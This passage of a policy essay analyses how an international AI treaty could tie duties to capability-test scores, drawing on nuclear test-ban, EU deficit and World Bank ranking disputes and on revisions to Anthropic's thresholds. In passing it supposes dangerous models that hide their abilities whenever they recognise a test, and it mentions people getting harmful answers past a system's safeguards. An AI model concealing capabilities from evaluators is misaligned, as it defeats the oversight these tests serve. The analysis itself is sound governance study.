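If crossing the threshold on either test is enough to trigger the treaty, a dangerous model goes undetected only when both tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If the model must cross the threshold on both tests, it is detected 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time and missed the other 36 per cent.

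The "either" rule suits a review or a presumption, because little harm is done if most of the models it catches turn out to be safe. The "both" rule suits a halt if governments mainly want to avoid stopping safe models, but it misses more than a third of the dangerous ones, which a government that wants to keep those off the market will find hard to accept. Requiring two of three looks like a good compromise, but it needs three good tests of the same ability, and testers already struggle to keep one up to date.

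A treaty can apply when a model crosses the line on either of two tests or only when it crosses both, and that choice can decide which company the treaty binds. On CAISI's two cyber tests, capture-the-flag and attacking a browser engine, Claude Mythos Preview scored above 50 per cent on both, while GPT-5.5 did so only on capture-the-flag. With the line at 50 per cent on each test, the "either" rule would cover both models and the "both" rule would cover only Mythos Preview.

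When tests measure different dangers, crossing the threshold on any one of them should normally be enough to trigger the treaty, since a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if it can't hack. But using more tests also produces more false alarms. If ten independent tests each wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe models, together they would flag about 40 per cent.

The 4 per cent figure is too optimistic because real tests share flaws. Suppose one dangerous model in ten hides its ability whenever it recognises a test, or shows it only with a kind of prompt that no tester has tried. Both tests miss all of these models. If each test still misses 20 per cent overall, it must miss about 11 per cent of the remaining models. The share that both tests miss is then:

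> 10% + 90% × 0.11² ≈ 11%

That is almost three times the 4 per cent that independent errors would give. A third test with the same blind spot would reduce the figure only to slightly above 10 per cent, and no number of such tests could reduce it further. (The "both" rule does a little better than before, missing 29 per cent instead of 36, because the two tests now tend to miss the same models.)

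A second test adds more protection if it can fail in a different way from the first. For example, drafters could pair a test that uses only prompts with one run after the model has had further training. Researchers could estimate how often both tests fail by deliberately hiding an ability in a set of models, running both tests on each, and counting the models in which both miss it.

Testing only models above a compute threshold means that dangerous models below it are missed too. If 15 per cent of dangerous models fall below the threshold and the test misses 20 per cent of the rest, 32 per cent go undetected. A power like the Commission's to call in models from below the threshold would catch some of them, provided someone noticed them.

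### Missing, botched and conflicting results

The invented clause imposes no duty on an untested model, so a developer could avoid the duty by never submitting its model. The simplest fix is to forbid the release of any covered model without a valid result. But then the agency could block a model by not testing it, and a government could do the same by withholding the agency's funding.

The consequence of a missing score should depend on who caused it. If the developer refused access or supplied a weakened version, the agency should treat the model as having scored 50. If the agency missed a deadline of, say, 30 days, the developer should be able to release the model with extra safeguards until the result arrives.

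The agency also has to know that the model exists. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, but only after finding out about the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. If a treaty used compute to select models for testing, its agency would need the same ability, or a developer could avoid the test by under-reporting the compute used in a training run.

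If part of a test fails, the remaining results may still show whether the model reached the threshold of 50. Suppose a server fails and eight of the 100 tasks never run. If the model solved at least 50 of the other 92, it reached the threshold regardless of the missing eight. If it solved 41 or fewer, it couldn't have reached 50 even by solving all eight. The agency needs to rerun the eight tasks only if the model solved between 42 and 49.

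Other faults push the score in a known direction. If the testers allowed half the required number of tokens, they probably understated the model's ability, so a score of 55 should still trigger the duty, but a score of 44 shouldn't clear the model. If the model found answers online, its score is probably too high, so the reverse applies: 44 should clear it and 55 shouldn't trigger the duty. A clause that voided every flawed test would let a developer that scored 55 escape the duty by pointing to a fault that had probably lowered the score.

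Two competent teams can also disagree. Suppose one reports 44 and the other 55. If each used a different set of 100 independent tasks, and the model can solve half of all such tasks, luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 14 per cent of the time. The treaty would bind the model if either score were enough to trigger it, but not if both scores had to cross the threshold. Pooling the results would also leave the model unbound, because it solved 99 of 200 tasks, just short of the threshold. All three rules are defensible, so members should choose one in advance. If both teams used the same tasks but one gave the model better tools, the higher score should count.

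The clause also needs a rule for the weeks in which a third team repeats a disputed test. Developers would have reason to dispute high scores if no duty applied during that time, and a full halt would give rival governments reason to dispute low ones. Requiring safeguards for a fixed period would give both less to gain from a dispute.

### Ending the duty

A duty that starts automatically also needs a way to end, and existing treaties offer little to copy. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly set out how a single state can leave. Finke was studying when states should relax a universal compute limit, but much of the analysis also applies to a duty on one model.

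Finke thinks limits based directly on capabilities might not need conditions for ending them, because they could capture the danger without a proxy, but considers this an unsolved problem. A score on 100 tasks is still a proxy, so a limit triggered by such a score needs those conditions.

A retest score below 50 should end the duty only if the first result was wrong, or if the tested skill doesn't come back when inspectors train the model further. Otherwise, the developer could end the duty by suppressing the skill.

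Usually the model will be as capable as before, and the agency will have to decide whether the world has become safe enough for it. Finke compares several conditions for deciding this. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but reflects the risk poorly, and developers could spend the time preparing to speed up once it expires. A period without AI incidents is somewhat better evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage an incident. Progress in safety research and in society's defences reflects the risk best but is harder to confirm.

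Even a concrete measure of progress can mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had allowed the model's release based on the 3,000 hours of testing, the safeguards could have failed within a week.

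For the agreement as a whole, Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If states couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Five years is far too long for a duty on a single model, which would be obsolete by then. The EU's timetable is closer to what a score trigger needs. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it has new reasons. (Article 52 gives this right only to designated models, not to those caught by the compute line.)

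Finke wants the states to approve the conditions, so that the organisation can't make them too lax or too strict on its own. If states also voted on each model, a government could keep a competitor's product off the market indefinitely. It would be better for the states to approve the exit test in advance and let the organisation apply it.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a leading data centre. This is meant to let members stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. But with a score trigger, a government whose leading company had a model that scored 60 could give notice and let the company release the model four months later. A treaty on AI could close this gap by keeping a departing state bound for any model that had crossed the threshold before the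 state gave notice. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a partial precedent, since a state that tries to withdraw during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

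## Earlier international limits that depended on a disputed measurement

No treaty yet ties a duty to an AI test score, but governments have argued for decades over other numbers that were meant to settle matters automatically. Three cases are well documented: a limit on nuclear tests, a limit on government deficits, and a nonbinding World Bank ranking that still came under pressure.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

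In July 1974 the American and Soviet leaders signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two sides arrived at that number. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, word came that the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, so the leaders probably chose 150 because it would disrupt the American weapons programme least.

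Both governments planned to estimate the size of each explosion, its yield, from seismic waves. Seismologists average the readings from many stations into a magnitude, then convert that into a yield:

> magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for geology

The constants A and B came from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic wave. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits the wave well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

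The correction made a large difference to estimated yields. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, puts the difference between the two sites at 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude, and B at about 0.79. If the difference is 0.35 units, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would be estimated at 416 kilotons with no correction and 250 with half the correction.

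An American Air Force office ran the monitoring network and applied the formula, whose constants the government kept secret. In 1976 the office began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. That choice is defensible for someone who worries more about missing a violation than about a false alarm, but it made false alarms very likely because the Soviet Union often tested close to the limit. Others thought any correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* calls the correction "at best an educated guess" and says the Carter administration introduced it rather than challenge the Soviet Union directly.

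From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who believed the accusation estimated the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons, while Sykes and a colleague estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 were close to 150 kilotons.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above that limit. Neither result showed cheating, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly more.

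Defense officials also misdescribed the margin of error. American estimates were supposed to be accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might actually be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. It was just as likely to measure 600 or more, and a government planning to cheat couldn't know which way the error would go.

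The treaty required both countries to exchange the yields of past tests at each site once they had ratified it, which would have helped to settle the correction. But the Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately. As a result, the exchange that could have eased those doubts didn't happen until 1988.

President Reagan wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Gordon (1986), in *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute*, reported that CIA experts called the plan "deficient", while Energy Department officials feared that Soviet visitors would learn too much about American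 weapons.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The CORRTEX method put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. American officials said the true yield was clearly below it, and they may well have been right, since the excess was within the method's margin of error. They had been much less forgiving when Soviet tests measured above the limit.

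Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the dispute to delay a complete ban on testing. Neither writer was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for an advocacy group. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as advantages. CORRTEX can't detect a secret test because it needs advance notice and a hole beside the bomb, and negotiating over it took time that could have gone to negotiating a ban.

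The two governments eventually agreed on detailed verification rules, including on-site measurement, and the Senate consented on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test a month later.

On-site measurement was also useful for calibrating the seismic method. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX if scientists calibrated the Soviet site and combined measurements from several types of seismic wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. With better methods, Sykes estimated that five Soviet tests since 1976 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. All five were consistent with compliance, though Sykes couldn't rule out an excess of up to 10 per cent. Such an excess was tolerable because the two governments had agreed to allow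 for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

### The European Union's 3 per cent deficit limit

European Union members are supposed to keep their annual government deficit below 3 per cent of GDP. A government that exceeds the limit can face recommendations, deadlines and eventually fines.

National statistics offices calculate the deficit under common European accounting rules and report it twice a year. The size of the deficit depends partly on definitions. For example, a state savings bank's payment to the government reduces the deficit if it counts as revenue, but not if it counts as a financial transaction.

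Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, sets the methods and can publish a reservation about a country's figures. National governments keep the accounts that the figures come from. The Council, where the finance ministers sit, decides whether a country has broken the rules and what to do about it.

Greece showed how little control over definitions is worth without control over the accounts. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) shows how four years of deficits changed within six months:

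| Year | Deficit reported in March 2004 (% of GDP) | Deficit reported in September 2004 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The revisions moved Greece's reported deficit from under the limit to over it in every year they covered. Greece had left out military spending, overestimated its tax revenue and overstated the surplus of its social security funds. The deficit figure for 2003 kept changing and reached 6.2 per cent in April 2007.

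In October 2009 Greece raised its reported 2008 deficit from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent, and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. The forecast revision is weaker evidence of false reporting, because some of the increase came from the economic crisis and overspending in an election year.

Eurostat had been suspicious of Greece's figures for years. Between 2004 and 2009 it made ten visits to Greece about them and published five reservations, but it had no power to audit the accounts. The Commission had asked for something close to that power in 2005. Member governments agreed only to exceptional visits limited to statistical matters. The rules relied on national offices to cooperate in good faith and made no provision for fraud. Greek officials sometimes passed on figures by phone, with no written record. This account comes from the Commission, which was defending its own staff and about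 to ask for more power, but the size of the revisions supports it.

France and Germany are almost the reverse case, because the dispute was about enforcement rather than their figures. The Council had already found that both had excessive deficits and set deadlines for correcting them. When the deadlines passed, the Commission recommended that the Council find the two countries' efforts inadequate and give them formal notice to act. Ministers voted on the proposals on 25 November 2003, but the required majority wasn't reached. The Council then put both procedures on hold, relying on the two governments' promises.

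The Commission sued, and the *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the Council's text because ministers had changed their earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission and had used the wrong voting rules. But the European Court of Justice also held that the failure to reach a majority was not a decision, so it could not be annulled. Ministers could therefore lawfully stall a procedure by not finding enough votes to continue it. As the economist Daniel Gros told VOA, the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

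Governments did not strengthen Eurostat's role in checking deficit data until July 2010. The European Commission had sought a right to examine public accounts directly where there were substantial doubts, in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 479/2009* (2010). In *Excessive deficit procedure* (2010), the European Parliament complained that Eurostat's 2004 warning had not led the Council to reform the system sooner.

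In 2011 the EU also changed how it votes on fines for countries that use the euro. Fines no longer need ministers' approval and take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects them. This is about as close as the EU has come to an automatic penalty. Yet when Spain and Portugal became liable to fines in 2016, the Commission recommended setting them at zero, and the Council agreed.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

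Doing Business scored about 190 economies from 0 to 100 on how easy their rules made it to run a company, then ranked them. Governments advertised good ranks and changed laws to get them, although no treaty depended on the scores or ranks.

World Bank staff sent questionnaires to local lawyers, accountants and officials about standard cases, such as how many days it took to register a small company. The staff compared each answer with the best performance anywhere and averaged the results across ten topics. The same team wrote the method, collected the answers and calculated the scores, and it worked for a bank owned by the governments it was ranking.

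Changes in method caused the first public controversy. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile, whose rank had moved between 25th and 57th since 2006. He said that recent falls were due more to changes in the method than to conditions in Chile. He later denied seeing signs of manipulation, but a Chilean minister outside the Bank could hardly have distinguished manipulation from an ordinary change in method.

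The Bank paused the ranking in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities, and its board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 WilmerHale reported that China was heading for 85th place in the 2018 edition while the Bank was negotiating with its members, including China, for more capital. Staff tested changes to the method, such as counting Hong Kong's results towards China's. They then altered some of China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, which lifted China to 78th. WilmerHale attributed this to pressure from the office of the Bank's president and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. It also found that staff changed data in the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan as the most improved economy.

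Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her conduct. The Fund's board reviewed them and decided they didn't conclusively show that she had played an improper role. Who applied the pressure is still disputed, but the Bank had already confirmed in its own review that the data were wrong and that China belonged in 85th place.

The Bank published the findings on 16 September 2021 and ended Doing Business the same day. Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It has no single overall ranking, and it publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. A treaty agency could also publish its detailed data, at least once its test tasks were no longer secret, but it would still need a single number to compare with the treaty's threshold.

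### What carries over to AI tests

Someone has to work out how much danger a score of 50 on a cyber test represents, just as nuclear scientists had to work out a bomb's yield from its seismic magnitude. The scientists could check their conversion by setting off a bomb of known yield. AI testers have no model whose ability to attack real networks they know independently. The closest substitute is a model in which researchers have hidden a known ability. Testing such a model shows whether the test can find the ability, but not how much harm the ability could do.

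Arguments about the margin of error are also likely to return. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that technical evidence can reduce uncertainty but that governments decide how much to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban and the United States asked for seven, but neither side based its figure on seismology. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold, with some objections exposing real defects and others serving to kill the agreement. Opponents of a score trigger would have an additional argument, since they could always say that better prompts might have raised a rival's score.

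One precaution is to apply the method to both sides' models before accusing anyone. The congressional study did this for nuclear tests, which made the accusation against the Soviet Union look much weaker. Governments should also agree in advance on how large an excess counts as a breach, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

A tolerance matters because parties tend to operate just below a limit. Sykes found a cluster of Soviet tests near 138 kilotons and cited a similar American peak somewhat below 150. Even with the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, a 138-kiloton test would measure above 150 about a quarter of the time. If developers aimed for a true ability of 48 per cent on the invented cyber test, their models would score at least 50 per cent about 38 per cent of the time by chance. Treaty members could then expect frequent disputes even if nobody cheated.

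Better measurement usually requires access, which exposes secrets. AI raises a worry much like the Energy Department's about Soviet visitors. Daley points out that even summary records of computer use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store those records and analyse them later with better AI. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal little beyond whether a country is complying, but nobody has shown that such systems would work against a determined government.

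AI evaluations differ from these earlier measurements because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, in which case even an honest tester with full access could record the wrong score. Monitoring a bomb test with a seismometer doesn't change the energy released, and auditing a deficit doesn't change its size. Greek officials could misreport their deficit, but later auditors could still find what they had spent.

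The older scales also last. A kiloton meant the same in 1991 as in 1974, so Sykes could use old recordings to improve the estimates, and the limit was still meaningful after diplomats had argued for 14 years. Accounting rules change, but statisticians can recalculate earlier deficits under the new ones. An AI test may be of little use within a year, and a treaty that took as long to repair as the nuclear one would have outlasted many tests by then.

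AI testers have one advantage over seismologists, who get a single chance to record each explosion. An agency that keeps a copy of a model can test it again with better methods whenever someone disputes the result. A late correction can still be useful, as it was when Greece's 2003 deficit figure was corrected in 2007, but a higher score on a retest comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights.

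## Who writes the test, and whether that person holds the discretion

A fixed score may leave the agency's staff nothing to decide, but somebody wrote the test, and somebody will have to rewrite it. The argument that a score trigger moves discretion instead of removing it has four steps:

1. A fixed score binds the staff only if the test stays fixed too, including its tasks, conditions and scoring rule.
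2. A fixed test soon stops working, because models improve, tasks leak or the danger changes.
3. So the treaty has to let someone revise the test.
4. Whoever revises the test can decide which models the treaty binds.

The first step is close to true by definition. METR's and OpenAI's tests did not last long, which supports the second. Drafters can delay the third by preparing reserve tests, but those run out or become outdated too. The fourth step is more doubtful, since someone may be able to change a test but not choose which models the change affects.

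### What a reviser can change

A reviser who never touches the number 50 can still change which models reach it.

| Choice | What it can do to a model that hasn't changed |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Swapping 10 tasks that the model solves for 10 that it can't lowers its score by 10 |
| Weights | Counting one kind of attack more heavily can put one company's model over the line and another's under it |
| Effort | Allowing a fourth attempt at each task can raise an expected score from 49 to 59 |
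| Reference models | One pair converts the old line to 26 on a new test and another pair to 30, so a model at 28 is bound or free |
| Retirement date | Raising the line early can spare a developer that was about to reach it |

The weights can determine which companies' models the treaty binds. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did better at capture-the-flag and Claude Mythos Preview did better at attacking a browser engine. Suppose the treaty's 100 tasks mix the two kinds, and the models do as well on them as they did for CAISI. With 50 tasks of each kind, GPT-5.5 would score about 56 and Mythos Preview about 61, so the treaty would bind both. With 25 capture-the-flag tasks and 75 browser tasks, Mythos Preview would score 59 and GPT-5.5 only 48, so the treaty would keep only Anthropic's model off the market. A reviser could defend either mix on technical grounds, and nobody could prove that the choice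 had anything to do with the companies.

The retirement date can favour a country in the same way. Suppose an American model reaches 50 in January and the best Chinese model is due to reach it in September. If the reviser raises the line to 60 in June, the American developer will have been subject to the duty for five months, and the Chinese developer never will be. If the reviser waits until December, both developers will have been subject to it.

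Sometimes a test changes without formal revision. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that its staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending its policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. The company thought the new tasks were better, and they may well have been. A treaty would have to say whether testers can replace tasks this way. Otherwise, the secretariat could end up rewriting Annex A while running the test.

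### Why institutions use rules and numbers

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that the two differ mainly in when officials work out what the law means. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers did that work before anybody drove. A ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court does the work afterwards. Rules cost more to write and less to apply, so they make sense when the same question comes up often. Applied to a score trigger, a simple version of the argument is:

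> models needed to justify a test = cost of writing it ÷ (cost of judging one model − cost of testing one model)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a good test costs $8 million to write and $200,000 to run, while a full expert judgement costs $1 million. The test pays for itself after ten models. An agency that saw twelve models a year would need the test to last ten months to break even, which is how long METR's first suite lasted. Speed limits don't have this problem, since they apply to millions of drivers and rarely need rewriting. The cost case for a score trigger is therefore weaker than it looks, though states that distrust the experts may be willing to pay extra for a rule.

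In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often adopt strict numerical methods because powerful outsiders won't trust their judgement. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Rival agencies, railways and power companies attacked the Corps's calculations, and under that pressure its methods became stricter and more uniform. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more openly on their own judgement.

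An international secretariat would resemble the Corps more than the French engineers, since it would have little authority of its own and very powerful critics. It would probably want a number to cite even if its experts could judge models more accurately without one. But the Corps's history also suggests that discretion can shrink when it moves to other people. Some of it disappeared because opponents could read the calculations and object to them, which would be much harder if an AI test were secret.

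Kevin Davis, Benedict Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry (2012), in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, study numbers that rank countries or organisations, such as the World Bank's Doing Business scores. They argue that producing an indicator is an exercise of power, because whoever decides what to count also sets a standard for how others should behave. An indicator also changes how people can object to a decision. If a score trigger blocked a company's product launch, its government would gain nothing by complaining to the political council, which had only applied the number. The government would have to show that the test gave too much weight to browser attacks, and that would take experts and access to the test's tasks. The American and Chinese governments could do this, but most others probably couldn't.

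### Revising before anyone knows the result

A good reply to the four-step argument is that revising a test for models that don't exist yet is very different from judging a model whose maker everyone knows. An official who rules on one company's finished model can help or hurt that company directly, while a reviser who moves the line from 50 to 55 changes it for everyone and may not know who will benefit.

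The strength of this reply depends on how well the reviser can predict scores. Suppose forecasters expect company A's next model to score 52 and company B's to score 60, and the reviser is considering raising the line from 50 to 55. The table shows each model's chance of reaching the line, assuming actual scores are normally distributed around the forecasts with the standard deviation shown.

| Typical forecast error | Company | Line at 50 | Line at 55 |
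|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | A | 75% | 16% |
| 3 points | B | Over 99% | 95% |
| 20 points | A | 54% | 44% |
| 20 points | B | 69% | 60% |

A reviser who wanted to favour A would gain almost nothing from the change when forecasts are poor, because it helps both companies about equally. When forecasts are good, it probably frees A's model and leaves B's bound, which is nearly as good for the reviser as ruling on A's model directly.

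So the reply works best when the reviser acts long before the models arrive and many developers are close together. Having many developers also helps because a reviser who wants to free a model at 52 has to free every other model between 50 and 55. If six companies from four countries have models in that range, rivals benefit too, but if A's model is the only one there, the general rule exempts only that model.

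These conditions mostly don't hold at the frontier of AI. A few companies build the leading models, and a company's next model usually has much the same strengths as its last. Forecasts of the exact level can be badly wrong, as Cotra's were, but it's easier to guess how countries will rank. A council in 2026 couldn't have known what next year's best model would score, but it could have been fairly confident that the model would be American.

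Some parties also know more than others about how models will score. Bello points out that companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A developer advising the agency on a new test might already know that its unreleased model scored 54 on similar tasks, while everyone else was guessing. If it recommended a threshold of 55, its advice would sound as technical as anyone else's.

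A treaty can keep the reviser from knowing for longer which models a new test will catch. It could apply each revision only to models whose training starts after members adopt it, and bar developers from advising on where to set the threshold. Members could also require a list of every known model that would move across the threshold under the proposed test, so that a suspicious pattern would at least be visible. The training-date rule would, however, leave a dangerous model already in training under the old test, even if everyone agreed that the old test was useless. I don't see a way to avoid this completely, because the agency most needs to change the test quickly in an emergency, which is also when it is most likely to know which model the change will catch.

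### Anthropic's reworded threshold

The clearest recent example of a threshold changing after a model had reached it comes from Anthropic's two written thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help for people with basic technical training. Until May 2026, the higher one covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons potentially far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

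In its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that the model already gave such teams "significant help" if the phrase was read very literally, because it made them more productive in general. It added that "many other models" also did so by that reading. The company still concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. It said it would probably revise the wording.

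The revision took effect on 26 May. The higher threshold now covers AI that can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. To meet it, a model must enable a well-resourced team to do work, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and "otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023.

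Two days later, in its report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic printed the old and new wordings side by side and called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It said its earlier arguments for why models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

The French non-profit CeSIA objects to this kind of arrangement. "A safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor," it concludes, as quoted by Bello.

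Anthropic has the better case on the content. A threshold that any useful assistant crosses can't be used to identify the dangerous ones, and the company had also reasoned that the higher threshold would be meaningless if it were equivalent to the lower one. The new wording is more specific, so an outsider can more easily argue that a model has crossed the threshold. The stakes were also lower than they sound, because Anthropic already applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview under the lower threshold and had decided for other reasons not to release the model generally.

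CeSIA objects to who made the change, and that objection stands even if the new wording is better. Anthropic's claim that the revision changed no verdict is true only on its own reading of the old text. On the literal reading, several models were over the threshold in April and may not have been in June. Anthropic, which would have borne the duty, chose between the two readings and then revised the text to remove the one it had rejected.

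The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often. Anthropic wrote a version in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. The July change, which is in Anthropic's current policy, covers the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend would likely continue rather than accelerate. That argument is reasonable, but someone worried about how much research already depended on AI could just as reasonably have decided the opposite. The company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

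Under the same policy, one official, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and can propose changes to the policy. The board must approve any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and since April the trust has also been able to approve the choice of outside reviewers. These are real checks, but they are all carried out by the company or a body tied to it. Anthropic seems to accept this limitation, since it writes in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments.

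Williams and Freund defend the company's broader rewrite in February, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow. Members of a treaty would face the same choice, since they would ignore a test they thought absurd. But the treaty could at least require that no revision exempt a model that has already crossed the threshold unless a body other than its developer agrees.

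### Who else can move a line

Anthropic's changes are easy to criticise partly because the company publishes a log of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies generally provide for periodic revision. Most of the policies don't rely heavily on numbers, though xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, give benchmarks a lot of weight in theirs. European law leaves this power with companies. Its code of practice asks them to define tiers of risk by what models can do but, as Bello notes, lets each company set its own.

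Governments also change which systems their rules cover. In 2025, the US government revoked the order that had required developers to report models trained above a set amount of compute. China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems in draft but exempted them in the final version. A government can also redefine a word that a threshold depends on. An American executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "super intelligence" as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" covers. If a treaty set its threshold at superintelligence and a court used that definition, every chatbot would already be above the threshold.

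### Revision in the draft treaties

The draft treaties of 2023 and 2025 set compute limits rather than test scores, but they also had to specify who can change those limits.

Miotti's 2023 draft gives two bodies a role in revising its limits. The member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, and Miotti expects the limits to fall as algorithms improve. A future agency, which members promise only to negotiate, would be "responsible for adjusting" the same limits. It could also lift the ban, which is the main limit, if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. These powers would give the agency a great deal of discretion, whatever number the treaty started with. The articles on revision don't specify how members would vote or which body would prevail if they disagreed.

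The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published two designs, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much more precise about procedure than the other. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, proposes changes to technical definitions. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute limits alone and immediately, for 30 days. The change then lapses unless an Executive Council of 15 states approves it. The council first tries for consensus, and if it has not reached one after 24 hours, it votes by simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so if ten attend and all vote, six states can confirm a limit that binds every state in the treaty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. Changes to the treaty's annexes go to a conference of all treaty members, on the council's recommendation.

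This is fast enough for AI, and the 30-day limit is a sensible check. But if it applied to a score trigger, the Director-General could respond to a company's model scoring 47 by lowering the threshold to 45 the same afternoon, which is just what states fear. The article doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue the change on the thirty-first day. Drafters could reduce the danger by allowing emergency changes only when they make the rule stricter, and by forbidding repeats.

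The institute's other design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with a council of only the United States and China, with room to add others. The drafters want few parties to have to approve changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But if both states must agree, each can block any revision, which is also a form of discretion. A government could block changes to a saturated test because it happened to bind its rival's models.

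All these procedures would give away more power over a test than over a compute limit. If a council halves a limit of 10²⁴ operations, anyone can work out which training runs the change affects, but if it replaces 40 secret cyber tasks, only people who have run models on the new tasks can tell which models are affected. Even a modest power to revise therefore needs more scrutiny when it applies to a test. Someone must also be willing to use that power. The European Commission can update its compute threshold by itself but hadn't done so by July 2026.

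### Four possible test-setting bodies

| Body | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Who is likeliest to capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
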